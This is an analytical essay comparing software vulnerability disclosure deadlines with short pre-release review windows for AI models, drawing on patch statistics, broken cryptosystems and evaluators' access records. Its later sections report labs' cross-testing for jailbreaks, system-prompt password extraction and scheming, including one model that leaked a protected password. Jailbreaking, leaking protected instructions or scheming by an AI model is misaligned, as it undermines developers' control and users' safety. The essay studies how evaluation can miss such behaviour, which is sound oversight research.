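*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran the Bugtraq mailing list, and found that publicly disclosing a flaw sped up the release of a patch. This supports the model's assumption that exposure hurts vendors, but it is only indirect evidence for deadlines, because a deadline is supposed to get the patch out before anyone publishes.

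Many maintainers are slow to fix flaws even after publication. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites an analysis of 4,080 fixes in open-source software, in which 26.4% of the flaws were still unpatched 30 days after disclosure. It also cites a study of 1,396 flaws in Python packages, where maintainers fixed about 41% only after the flaw was public, with a median delay of two months. Volunteers who give their software away have few customers to lose, so their λ in the model is low, and neither publication nor the threat of it will make them fix flaws much faster.

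Other vendors can also put a vendor under time pressure. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared flaws shared by different numbers of vendors and found that both rivals and vendors in unrelated markets affected how quickly a vendor patched. This is probably because the first patch reveals the flaw, which puts the other affected vendors under a deadline they didn't choose. But vendors with shared code don't all patch at the same time. *The Attack of the Clones*, a study of 1,593 flaws on 8.4 million computers, found gaps of up to 118 days between their patches, with a median of 11 days.

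Competition may not speed up patching when vendors don't share a flaw. Jo (2024), in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, examined browser patches from 2009 to 2018 and found that vendors patched faster when the market was more concentrated, that is, when there was less competition.

### What happened when the Zero Day Initiative set a deadline

On 4 August 2010 the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys vulnerability reports, gave vendors six months to fix the flaws it reported to them, effective immediately. Until then it had let them take as long as they liked. McQueen, Wright and Wellman (2011), in *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?*, used the change as a before-and-after test. They compared the flaws ZDI reported in the 87 days after the announcement with those it reported in an 87-day period ending six months before the announcement.

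| | Before the deadline | After the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 56 | 81 |
| Median days from report to patch or publication | 190 | 118 |
| Patched within six months | 48% | 74% |
| Published without a patch | 1 (2%) | 12 (15%) |

The share that took longer than six months fell by half, from 51.8% to 25.9%. A difference that large would occur by chance about once in 800 comparisons if vendors had not changed. But ZDI also published more flaws that had no patch, roughly one extra for every two extra timely patches.

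This is better evidence than most, because ZDI introduced its deadline suddenly and a gradual trend would not have halved the slow cases within a few months. But McQueen and colleagues did not compare these flaws with a group that had no deadline, and the mix of vendors and flaws may have changed between the two periods. Google and the security firm Rapid7 also announced deadlines that summer, so some vendors may have been responding to tougher attitudes in general rather than to ZDI in particular.

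ZDI also set a single deadline of 4 February 2011 for 172 older reports. It eventually published 29 of them without a patch, 16 within days of that date, so vendors could see that it would enforce its deadlines.

### Project Zero's record on 90 days

By 29 July 2025, Project Zero had 1,927 reports that were subject to both the 90-day deadline and the 14-day grace period. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them (85%) within 90 days and another 238 (12%) during the grace period. The remaining 60 became public without a patch.

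Every report had a deadline, so the 97% on-time figure does not show what vendors would have done without one. Project Zero also reports that one vendor became 40% faster at fixing flaws in the same product over seven years, and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Both changes could be due to deadlines, or to vendors taking security more seriously for other reasons. Schoen (2022), who analysed Project Zero's figures for 2019 to 2021, warned that vendors may act faster on the team's reports both because it is a trusted source and because it will publish.

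Over those three years the average time to fix fell from 67 days to 52:

| Average days to fix | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 71 | 63 | 64 |
| Microsoft | 85 | 87 | 76 |
| Google | 49 | 22 | 53 |
| Linux | 32 | 22 | 15 |
| All others | 63 | 54 | 29 |
| Everyone | 67 | 54 | 52 |

If every row had kept its 2019 share of the reports, the 2021 average would have been 53 days, so changes in those shares do not explain the fall. But about two-thirds of the improvement comes from the "others" row, which covers 43 vendors and whose membership varied with what the researchers chose to examine. Schoen acknowledges that this row may reflect new targets more than faster vendors. Apple improved by only 7 days and Microsoft by 9. The deadline was 90 days throughout, so its length cannot explain why vendors sped up.

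Much of the apparent further drop in fix times in the newest figures comes from timing. The flaws in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025*, which covers reports from June to December 2025, took about 81 days to fix on average, while the 57 fixed flaws on Project Zero's 2026 list took 48. A flaw reported in September could be on the fixed list by 3 November only if the vendor fixed it quickly. Flaws that took longer were still open, so the 48-day average leaves them out.

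A fairer count includes only the 46 reports whose 90 days had expired by 3 November 2026. Vendors had fixed 37 of them (80%) on time and three more in the grace period, and six were still open. If each open flaw is counted at its age on that date, the average fix time is at least 68 days. Vendors still look faster than in 2025, but by a much smaller margin, and they met the deadline no more often than in 2019–2021.

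### Patches that arrive at the last moment

In the worked example, the vendor releases its patch exactly on the deadline. If deadlines influence when real vendors release patches, those patches should also cluster just before the deadline.

In Project Zero's totals, 298 flaws were still unfixed after 90 days, and vendors fixed 238 of them (80%) in the next 14 days. Some of those patches would have come then anyway, since vendors get the extra 14 days only for patches they have already scheduled. But if vendors had ignored the deadline, the number of flaws still unfixed after those 14 days would probably have been higher than the actual 60.

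On 28 October 2025, Microsoft fixed seven Windows flaws that Project Zero had reported between 17 July and 14 August. The two oldest had been reported 103 days earlier, and their grace period ended the next day. Microsoft normally releases security patches on the second Tuesday of the month, and the next one, 11 November, would have been too late for those two. The other five had been reported only 75 to 89 days earlier, and their fixes seem to have been released along with those for the two oldest. Every Windows flaw on the 2025 list took between 75 and 103 days to fix. Microsoft fixed flaws much faster in 2026, which suggests that it did not always need so long.

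The bunching of fixes near the deadline suggests that deadlines mainly affect slow repairs. Linux developers took an average of 25 days to fix flaws in 2019–2021, so a 90-day limit is unlikely to have sped up many of those fixes. An average across all vendors therefore includes many repairs that the deadline did not affect.

Anyone can see when a developer adds a patch to an open-source browser's public code and when a version containing it reaches users, so it is possible to measure how long each stage of a fix takes.

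| Browser project, 2019–2021 | Report to public patch | Public patch to release |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 5 days | 25 days |
| Firefox | 17 days | 21 days |
| WebKit (used in Apple's Safari) | 12 days | 61 days |

For the 75 browser flaws in Schoen's figures, developers took about 9 days to write the patch, and another 37 days passed before users got it. A vendor under pressure can therefore gain most by releasing more often, without its programmers having to work faster. The weeks between the public patch and the release are also dangerous, because attackers can read the patch before users get it. Firefox holds back its security patches to shorten that period.

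### Hurried and incomplete patches

A vendor can meet a deadline with a patch that doesn't work. In one study of 4,080 security fixes, about 7% failed to remove the flaw completely (cited in *SoK*, a review of AI and vulnerability research by Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026). Attackers take advantage of such failures. Stone (2022), then at Project Zero, reported that of the 18 previously unknown flaws that defenders caught attackers using in the first half of 2022, at least nine were related to flaws that vendors had already patched.

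TechTarget reports that ZDI staff have described some vendors' fixes as "placebo" patches because they leave the underlying problem in place. Companies that install one believe they are safe, then have to pay to patch again when the vendor issues a corrected version.

None of these sources compares patches that vendors wrote under a deadline with patches they wrote without one, so they can't show whether deadlines cause bad patches. Vendors also release bad patches when they have plenty of time. In *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches* (2022), the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) announced shorter deadlines for flaws that survive a faulty fix, so that a vendor gains less by rushing out a poor one. ZDI evidently did not think that more time would improve patches. Project Zero tries to prevent bad patches by helping vendors check their work, and it has several times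 found that a first attempt was incomplete or introduced a new flaw.

Installing patches in a hurry can cause trouble even when the patches are sound. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency within a week. The Associated Press reported that organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found, and that this rush can cause glitches. It also reported that the director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the NSA's outage. There was no evidence that the outages were connected, and Microsoft said its own did not stem from AI. The organisations were presumably already hurrying because they feared attacks, and shorter disclosure deadlines would add to that pressure.

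### Attacks after publication

When a vendor misses a deadline, attackers also learn about an unpatched flaw. Bilge and Dumitras (2012) studied attacks on flaws that were not yet public by comparing when exploits became available with when the flaws were disclosed. These attacks lasted 312 days on average, and attacks increased after disclosure. Secrecy had protected users from most attackers, but not from the few who already knew about the flaws.

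An increase in attacks after publication does not prove that publication caused it, since people who find flaws often publish them because attacks have already begun. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) gives better evidence of causation by comparing flaws whose details became fully public with flaws that went through limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack. Microsoft made much the same argument against Google in 2015, but without figures. Publishing an unpatched flaw on day 90 is therefore likely to harm some users.

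Public records do not yet show that AI has made this worse, although it ought to have by now. Lbath and colleagues examined more than 300,000 vulnerability records from the past decade and the timelines of about 1,400 coordinated disclosures. The number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, but the times from report to fix and from disclosure to attack had not changed noticeably. This is hard to reconcile with Project Zero's new working assumption that attacks follow patches almost immediately.

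Poor records may explain part of the disagreement. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) collected dates for 3,756 flaws that attackers are known to have used. None of the records gave the date the vendor first heard of the flaw, so they can't be used to calculate how long the vendor took to fix it. Only 590 had dates for both an attack and a patch. In about two-thirds of cases, the "attack" date was only the day a catalogue listed the flaw as exploited. Dates like these might not show a fall from two weeks to two hours.

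A patch released on time still protects nobody until people install it. Lbath and colleagues note that in large organisations, a patch for desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. On Android phones, Google (2023) found several cases in 2022 where the original vendor had released a patch but the phone's manufacturer had not passed it on, which let attackers use old flaws as if they were new. A finder's deadline puts pressure on whoever receives the report, but often not on the others who must pass on or install the patch.

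### Does the number of days matter?

A deadline that vendors expect to be enforced seems to get some flaws patched sooner, mostly those that would have taken longest to fix. The ZDI comparison is the best evidence for this, and the rush of fixes during Project Zero's grace period is consistent with it. Much less is known about how long the deadline should be.

Project Zero kept its standard deadline at 90 days from 2014 onwards, so its thousands of reports cannot show whether 60 or 120 days would have worked better. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) cut its deadline from 180 days to 120 and says this helped reduce the time vendors took to fix flaws. Its research manager, Brian Gorenc, told eWeek that deadlines give vendors "the extra push". But ZDI has not published as careful a comparison for this change as it did for its first deadline, and it may have cut the limit partly because vendors were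 already getting faster.

ZDI has not always enforced its limit, either. After the 2010 announcement, vendors patched nine flaws up to a month late, and ZDI waited for the patches. McQueen and colleagues took this as flexibility towards vendors that were responding. A vendor that has seen ZDI wait may plan to take more than 120 days.

For deadlines of 60 days or less, the evidence is thinner still. McQueen and colleagues looked at 473 flaws that ZDI disclosed between November 2009 and April 2011, and found that only about 17% had taken less than 60 days to fix. They doubted that 45 or 60 days was practical for most flaws. They also looked at 15 flaws that contestants had used at Pwn2Own, a well-publicised hacking competition. Vendors fixed seven within 60 days, including five within 20, but had not fixed another five after 310 days or more. Publicity probably explains some of the quick repairs,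 but it did not help with the slow ones, for which the vendors had no deadline.

Google's coming cuts to its disclosure deadline, first to 60 days and then to 30, will be the first large test of short deadlines. AI will be changing how quickly vendors fix flaws and attackers exploit them over the same period, so comparing Project Zero's figures from before and after the cuts won't isolate the deadline's effect. A better test would compare similar flaws in the same vendors' products, some reported by Project Zero and some by finders with longer deadlines, such as VulnCheck.

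## What changes when the clock times a search and not a repair?

Project Zero's clock starts when the team sends a vendor a report of a flaw it can already demonstrate, so the vendor only has to repair it. The clock on an AI review starts when the reviewer gets access to the model, and at that point nobody may know whether there is anything to find. The records of the Zero Day Initiative and Project Zero therefore show how quickly vendors repair known flaws under a deadline, but not how quickly anyone would find unknown ones.

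### The two clocks side by side

| | Disclosure deadline | AI review window |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | A finder reports a flaw | A reviewer gets access to a model |
| What has to happen in time | The vendor ships a patch | The reviewer finds any dangerous capability and the developer deals with it |
| Who holds the information | The finder and the vendor both know the flaw | The developer knows the model best, but perhaps nobody knows of the danger |
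| Default at expiry | The finder publishes | The developer releases |
| Whom silence favours | The vendor until the deadline, then nobody | The developer |
| Whether a fix exists | Usually, as a patch | Not always |
| Whether a release can be undone | Nobody can recall published details, but a later patch limits the harm | The developer can switch off a hosted model but cannot recall downloaded weights |

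What happens by default when time runs out matters most. Under a voluntary review, a reviewer that reports nothing has in effect approved the model, whether it tested thoroughly and found nothing or spent the fortnight getting its tools to work. Unlike a shorter disclosure deadline, which puts more pressure on the company that made the product, a shorter review window puts more pressure on the reviewer and less on the developer.

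The burden of proof also shifts to the reviewer. ScanView's vendor can hardly dispute the evidence when a doctored image file takes over a computer. Someone reviewing an AI model has to produce evidence before the window closes, and the developer may reply that the test was unrealistic or that the released version will have better safeguards.

A convincing finding may not lead to a quick fix. ScanView's programmers can correct the faulty lines without making the program worse at displaying scans. But a model's skill at finding software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, so its developer may not want to remove that skill. The developer can instead train the model to refuse some requests, filter what users send, or sell access only to approved customers. These measures are not always ready when the model is. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new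 frontier models until its misuse filters improved, according to Johnson.

A two-week review window matters much more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. If the model is hosted, outsiders can keep searching after release and the developer can act on what they find, although some harm may already have happened. If the weights are open, the developer can keep the model out of attackers' hands only if reviewers find the problem before the window ends.

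### How long flaws stay hidden

Software security has a record of searches as well as deadlines. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues measured how long flaws lasted in 11 open-source projects, from the change that introduced each flaw to the change that removed it. The average across about 5,400 flaws was 1,501 days, or a little over four years. It was about two years in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, and about seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The researchers had to estimate most of the starting dates, using a method that is unreliable for any single flaw but fairly accurate on average.

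These lifetimes include the repair, but it usually takes up only a small part of them. In httpd, a web server, the median flaw lasted 1,576 days. *OSS Myths and Facts* (2024) found that developers took a median of about 87 days to resolve a flaw, both in httpd and in Hadoop, a data-processing system. The two studies used different samples, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a flaw in httpd typically lasted about 18 times as long as its repair took. A disclosure deadline could have shortened only the last few months.

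Other estimates also exceed a year. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, estimated in its *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) that flaws go undetected for about four years, but warned that its method probably overstated the figure. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* found that half the flaws it examined stayed unfixed for more than a year.

The flaw lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured fit an exponential curve well, as they would if a flaw had the same chance of being removed each day. If that chance is constant and the average lifetime is 1,501 days, developers would remove about 1% of flaws within 14 days of introducing them, 2% within 30 days and 6% within 90.

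An AI reviewer should do much better than that, because nobody was searching most of this code full-time, and a reviewer starts with a list of abilities to test for. But the study could only count flaws that somebody eventually found, and any that are still hidden would raise the average.

More automation did not obviously help at the time. Developers increasingly used *fuzzing*, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that fuzzing did not significantly shorten how long memory flaws lasted, even though it is best suited to finding that kind of flaw. The average age of a flaw at repair rose by about 43 days a year. The researchers thought the most likely reason was that developers were adding flaws at least as fast as they were fixing them.

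In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study from the American research institute RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined more than 200 exploits that a skilled private group, which they call BUSBY, collected between 2002 and 2016. They estimated that an exploit lasted an average of 6.9 years from its private discovery until the flaw became public. About a quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. More than half the flaws were still unknown to the public when the study ended, so the average depends on a statistical model. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also cautions that the collection was small and may have been unusual.

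Still, these flaws were findable, since BUSBY had found them, yet vendors and other researchers missed many of them for years. Ablon and Bogart looked for traits, such as flaw type or platform, that would predict a long or short life, and found none that stood out statistically. Alexopoulos and colleagues likewise found no link between a flaw's type and its lifetime within the projects where they had enough data. A reviewer with two weeks could not have used these traits to decide where to look.

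Demonstrating a flaw also took time. BUSBY's researchers needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw they had already found into a working exploit, which is longer than Musk's entire window. That figure is out of date because AI models now write exploits much faster.

The lifetimes are probably out of date as well. In the 2022 study, flaws in Firefox lasted 3.7 years on average, but Mozilla's results with Claude Mythos suggest that AI has since greatly increased the rate of discovery. Those results also show how many flaws people had missed in about twenty years of searching.

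### Encryption that survived years of review

Cryptographers search for flaws harder than most programmers do, and they do it in public. NIST, the US standards agency, runs contests to choose encryption methods that future quantum computers should not be able to break. Entrants publish their designs, and other experts spend years attacking them, which is far longer than any AI review that has been proposed.

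SIKE, one of the entries, grew out of SIDH, a 2011 method that lets two people agree on a secret key over an open line. NIST moved SIKE into the fourth round of the contest on 5 July 2022, according to *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023). On 30 July, somebody posting as Doge Protocol (2022) shared Castryck and Decru's attack on NIST's mailing list. The first version recovered a key at SIKE's lowest security level in about 62 minutes on one processor core. Better software later took ten minutes at that level and three and a quarter hours at the highest.

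In SIDH, each person follows a secret chain of steps from a public starting curve to another curve. They publish the final curve and the positions to which the chain moved two marker points. Earlier general attacks had to search for the whole chain, which would have taken impossibly long. Castryck and Decru guessed only the first few steps and used the marker points to check the guess. A correct guess produces a particular mathematical coincidence, according to a theorem Kani published in 1997, and a wrong guess almost never does. An attacker can therefore recover the key in pieces, confirming each one before guessing the next.

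The theorem was already 14 years old when SIDH appeared, and SIDH's design included the marker points from the start. Nobody publicly combined the two in this way for the next 11 years.

Rainbow, a 2005 method for signing digital documents, was one of three finalists in NIST's contest for signatures. In 2022 Beullens's *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* showed how to recover a secret key in an average of 53 hours. The attack makes a random guess with about a one-in-fifteen chance of being useful, spends three and a half hours solving the resulting equations, and tries again if it fails. Beullens estimated that the slightly stronger version in the final round would take about 256 times as much work, or roughly a year and a half on the same laptop. Rainbow's higher security levels remained out of practical reach. NIST did not select Rainbow, and IBM Research's *Breaking Rainbow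 takes a weekend on a laptop* gives the attack as the reason.

Rainbow had been public for 17 years, but researchers had tried hard to break it for only part of that time. By Beullens's account, cryptanalysis of Rainbow was active in the early 2000s, slowed by about 2008, and picked up again once Rainbow entered NIST's contest. Several improved attacks followed. One cut the estimated work of breaking Rainbow at the lowest security level by a factor of about a million, though Rainbow's designers argued that the scheme still met NIST's requirements. The 17 years therefore overstate how much researchers had searched for attacks. An AI developer that cites two weeks of review with no findings could mislead people in the same way if its reviewers spent only a few hours on the model.

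AI found the weakness in a more recent entry. HAWK, another signature method, appeared in 2022 (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, 2026). It passed an 18-month evaluation to reach the third round of a later contest (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*). HAWK hides a highly regular grid of points, called a lattice, by presenting it in a different form. Van Gent and Pulles, two Dutch cryptographers, had already made progress towards recovering the hidden lattice. Van Gent now thinks they were one modest step short (Leiden University, 2026), and an AI model found that step.

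*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026), written for Anthropic, describes the resulting attack. The attack reduces finding the key to a standard lattice problem of about half the expected size. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026).

SIKE and Rainbow can't be used to estimate how often review misses flaws, because both are cases where it did. NIST adopted several other schemes after the same process. But the two cases show that experts can study a system for a long time without finding a weakness that later takes minutes or days to exploit.

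NIST also had a different default from the AI proposals. On 5 July 2022 it moved SIKE to another round of review instead of approving it for use, and the attack became public 25 days later. If SIKE had been in a fixed window that ended in release, people might already have been using it by then.

### The chance of a miss

The closest comparison should be a search with a time limit, such as a *penetration test*, in which a company hires people to spend a fixed number of days trying to break into its systems. Their report lists the flaws they found, but nobody can count the ones they missed unless someone planted flaws beforehand or finds the rest later. Hacking contests don't help much either. Contestants at Pwn2Own prepare their attacks before they arrive, so the clock times the demonstration more than the search.

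A simple model can at least show what the answer depends on. Suppose a model has one dangerous capability, and *n* testers look for it for *T* weeks. Each tester has the same constant chance of finding it in any short period, at a rate of *r* per week. If the window is cut into *k* equal slices, the chance of a miss in each slice is about 1 − rnT/k. The chance of a miss in every slice is that number multiplied by itself *k* times, and as the slices get shorter it approaches

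exp(−rnT)

With one tester, a rate of 0.5 and a two-week window, this is exp(−1), or 37%.

But some capabilities are much easier to find than others. One may show up in the first hour, while another appears only after weeks of work on prompts and tools. Suppose that *r* varies from one capability to the next according to a *gamma distribution*, a flexible curve for quantities that cannot be negative. It has a shape *a* and a rate *b*, and its average is a/b. Averaging the chance of a miss over all possible values of *r* gives

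∫ exp(−rnT) × [bᵃ rᵃ⁻¹ exp(−br) / Γ(a)] dr = (b / (b + nT))ᵃ

where Γ(a) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, the average rate is still 0.5, but about a quarter of capabilities now have a rate below 0.05, and about a sixth have a rate above 1. These values are only an illustration, since nobody has measured them for real models.

| Length of window, one tester | Missed if every capability is equally hard to find | Missed if difficulty varies |
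|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 61% | 71% |
| 2 weeks | 37% | 58% |
| 4 weeks | 14% | 45% |
| 12 weeks | 0.25% | 28% |
| 52 weeks | Almost none | 14% |

The two columns differ so much because testers find the easy capabilities first. When difficulty varies, the average weekly discovery rate for capabilities still hidden falls from 0.5 to 0.17 after two weeks and to 0.04 after twelve, so each extra week finds less. Cutting the share of missed capabilities to 5% takes one tester six weeks if all are equally hard to find, but 399 weeks, or more than seven years, if difficulty varies.

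The exponential pattern in the 2022 study seems to support the constant rate. However, the study left out flaws nobody had found, and no flaw could have lasted longer than the code had existed, so it would tend to miss the flaws that are hardest to find. The RAND data hint slightly that difficulty varies. With a constant rate and an average life of 6.9 years, the first quarter of the exploits would have taken about two years to become public, but they took only a year and a half. AI capabilities probably vary in difficulty at least as much as software flaws do, so the right-hand column is the more realistic guide to the general pattern, if not to the exact numbers.

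The model also shows that a clean report may be weak evidence of safety. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI model has some dangerous capability. After two weeks without a finding, that chance should fall to about 8% if the rate of discovery is constant, or 13% if difficulty varies. After twelve weeks, it should be 0.06% if the rate is constant, or 6.5% if difficulty varies, which is still about a third of the initial estimate.

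All these figures assume that the reviewer can search until the last day. If the developer needs a week to respond to a finding, a two-week window leaves one week for the search. The share of capabilities found in time then drops from 63% to 39% if the rate is constant, and from 42% to 29% if difficulty varies. A disclosure deadline doesn't have this problem, because the finder has finished searching before the clock starts.

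### When more testers can replace more time

Both formulas depend on *n* and *T* only through their product, so twelve testers working for one week do as well as one tester working for twelve weeks. For some searches this is nearly true. A lab can run a fuzzing tool on a thousand computers at once, or have a thousand copies of an AI model each try a different prompt or inspect a different file, and the copies hardly need to wait for one another.

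Extra testers help less if they all overlook the same things. In the second formula, a capability that is hard for one tester to find is equally hard for all of them. If the testers' blind spots are instead unrelated, a capability that one tester would take years to notice might be obvious to the next, and the chance that all of them miss it is (b / (b + T))ᵃⁿ. The next table uses the same illustrative values and a two-week window.

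| Number of testers | Missed if they share blind spots | Missed if their blind spots are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 58% |
| 2 | 45% | 33% |
| 6 | 28% | 3.7% |
| 12 | 20% | 0.14% |

Real testers fall in between, since most have read the same papers and use similar tools. Even so, variety can matter more than speed. One tester working ten times as fast for the same two weeks would still miss 22%, far more than six ordinary testers with unrelated blind spots would.

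The security record gives some support for the idea that a new approach can find flaws that more of the same effort would miss. Ablon and Bogart note that fuzzing often finds different flaws than people find by reading code. More cryptographers refining the known general attacks on SIKE would probably not have broken it in 2022, but one person who saw how to use Kani's theorem could have done so years earlier. HAWK was broken after an AI model joined a search in which human experts had come close.

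Musk's plan could benefit from such variety, because several rival labs would test each model, presumably with different methods and suspicions. But if they mostly ran the shared test suite that Musk also described, a dozen labs would miss much the same things as one, and the extra reviewers would add work but little protection.

Adding more reviewers, or more varied ones, does little to speed up steps that have to happen in order. A reviewer may need to see how a model fails one test before designing the next, or to train the model further before trying it on a harder task. More computers can speed up some of that training, but only to a point. A test that needs five such rounds of four days each takes 20 days, so it will not fit into a two-week review.

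## Could a few weeks of testing find a model's dangerous capabilities?

On 10 July 2025, OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for severe risks, its first checkpoint of GPT-5. METR sent back preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR had four weeks of access and spent about three of them on active testing, apparently the longest period anyone has documented for a recent model.

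miclchen collected this case and others from evaluators' reports and from *system cards*, the safety documents that developers publish with new models. Two of the testers are government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). SecureBio specialises in biological risks.

| Model and release date | Tester | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
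| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks, depending on the account |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks of access, 3 of work |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | A one-week window, with at least 2–3 days of attacks on the model |
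| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, on two checkpoints |

METR had access to GPT-5 for 20 working days, just enough to meet the European minimum. Nobody else in the table had that long. Outside testers had longer with at least one older model, GPT-4o, working on successive versions for roughly two and a half months before its release in May 2024.

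The list covers only cases where somebody published a duration, and miclchen compiled it with an AI model and spot checks, so it can't support an average. It may also overstate the time spent testing. A tester who gets access seven days before launch may lose some of those days to setting up tools, and may have to hand in results before the last day.

Testers have recently had better access, though not always more time. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer built-in refusals) and the model's raw reasoning. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) dated its observations 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release on 9 November. But access still depends on the developer. Anthropic reportedly gave UK AISI no access to Mythos 5.1 before its September release, the first time it had left the institute out (Kelly,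 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

### The test between rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have already tried something like Musk's plan. In early summer 2025 each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results in late August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT before GPT-5 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*). Each lab switched off some of its models' external filters so that they wouldn't block the tests. OpenAI ran its tests entirely through Anthropic's public API.

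OpenAI's tests covered four kinds of behaviour. The first was whether a model follows its developer's instructions over a user's. In one test, OpenAI hid a password in the instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Both Claude models kept the password secret every time, as did o3. They also did well on a harder version, though in one example Opus 4's reasoning identified the trick and concluded that it should return nothing, but it then printed the password.

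The Claude models were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's trained refusals. On questions that test whether a model makes up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and got more wrong. In tests of scheming, or deceiving people in pursuit of a goal, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning turned on than off.

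Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, performed well, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were open to misuse, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI agreed that its models could be better at resisting misuse. It valued Anthropic's more unusual tests, on subjects such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", because they put its models in situations it would not normally have tried.

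This somewhat supports the idea that rivals have different blind spots. But OpenAI also said that most of Anthropic's findings matched its own research priorities, and that it had already seen similar results for its reasoning models. Nothing in its account suggests that Anthropic found a serious danger that OpenAI had missed.

The exercise was also not designed to find a dangerous capability. The models were already public, so a bad result could not have delayed their release, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results came out. The labs mostly tested *propensities*, or what a model tends to do, and did not try to establish the most it could do. A model that refuses to help with a weapon in every test may still have the knowledge to help, and someone who gets past the refusals can use that knowledge.

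The labs also had little time to adapt their tests. For one set, OpenAI took long sequences of prompts that its staff had found worked against its own models and replayed them word for word against Claude. Claude may be vulnerable to different prompts, and finding those would have meant starting again by hand. In one jailbreak test, Claude trailed o3 until OpenAI corrected the automated grader's mistakes. A reviewer in a hurry might have reported the uncorrected ranking.

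OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have repeated the evaluations, on either unreleased or public models. Relations were already poor when the results appeared. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier that month, alleging that OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms of service.

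### Skills with a ready-made test

A reviewer can learn a lot about a known skill in a few days if a test for it already exists. For example, UK AISI has a simulated corporate network on which a model must carry out a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours. Ball and Frazier (2026) report in *Kicking the Tires* that Claude Mythos completed the attack with some reliability.

This kind of test suits a short window because the result is hard to dispute. The model either takes over the network or it doesn't, and a single success proves the ability. The reviewer also doesn't need many attempts. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, ten attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success, and the reviewer can run all ten at once.

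Ball and Frazier propose that CAISI test new models for two or three weeks before general release, mainly to give defenders time to prepare. If CAISI finds that a model threatens, say, local governments' computer systems, the federal cybersecurity agency could help those governments prepare. This is a sensible use of a short window, since defenders need only a rough idea of what the model can do. But the two or three weeks would have to cover both the testing and the preparation.

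Biology has ready-made tests too, and SecureBio ran its own on two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in eight days. For AI research, METR tested Mythos 5.2 on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a task in which, as the name suggests, a model uses limited resources to try to speed up the training of a small language model. Relying mainly on that result and information from Anthropic, METR concluded that Mythos 5.2 was substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

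Existing tests, though, can't measure the full extent of a model's ability once it gets nearly everything right. The score then shows only that the model has at least the ability the test measures. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the version it gave to security partners in April 2026, that the model had reached this point on many of the company's most concrete tests. That left Anthropic with trends in past performance, which it called highly noisy, and its own staff's impressions, which it called subjective. By August the same had happened to its best tests of automated research, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that document. A reviewer who starts with last year's tests may need most of the review period to build new ones.

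### When a model does badly on a test

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second one two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Other testers might have run the tests they already had and reported finding nothing.

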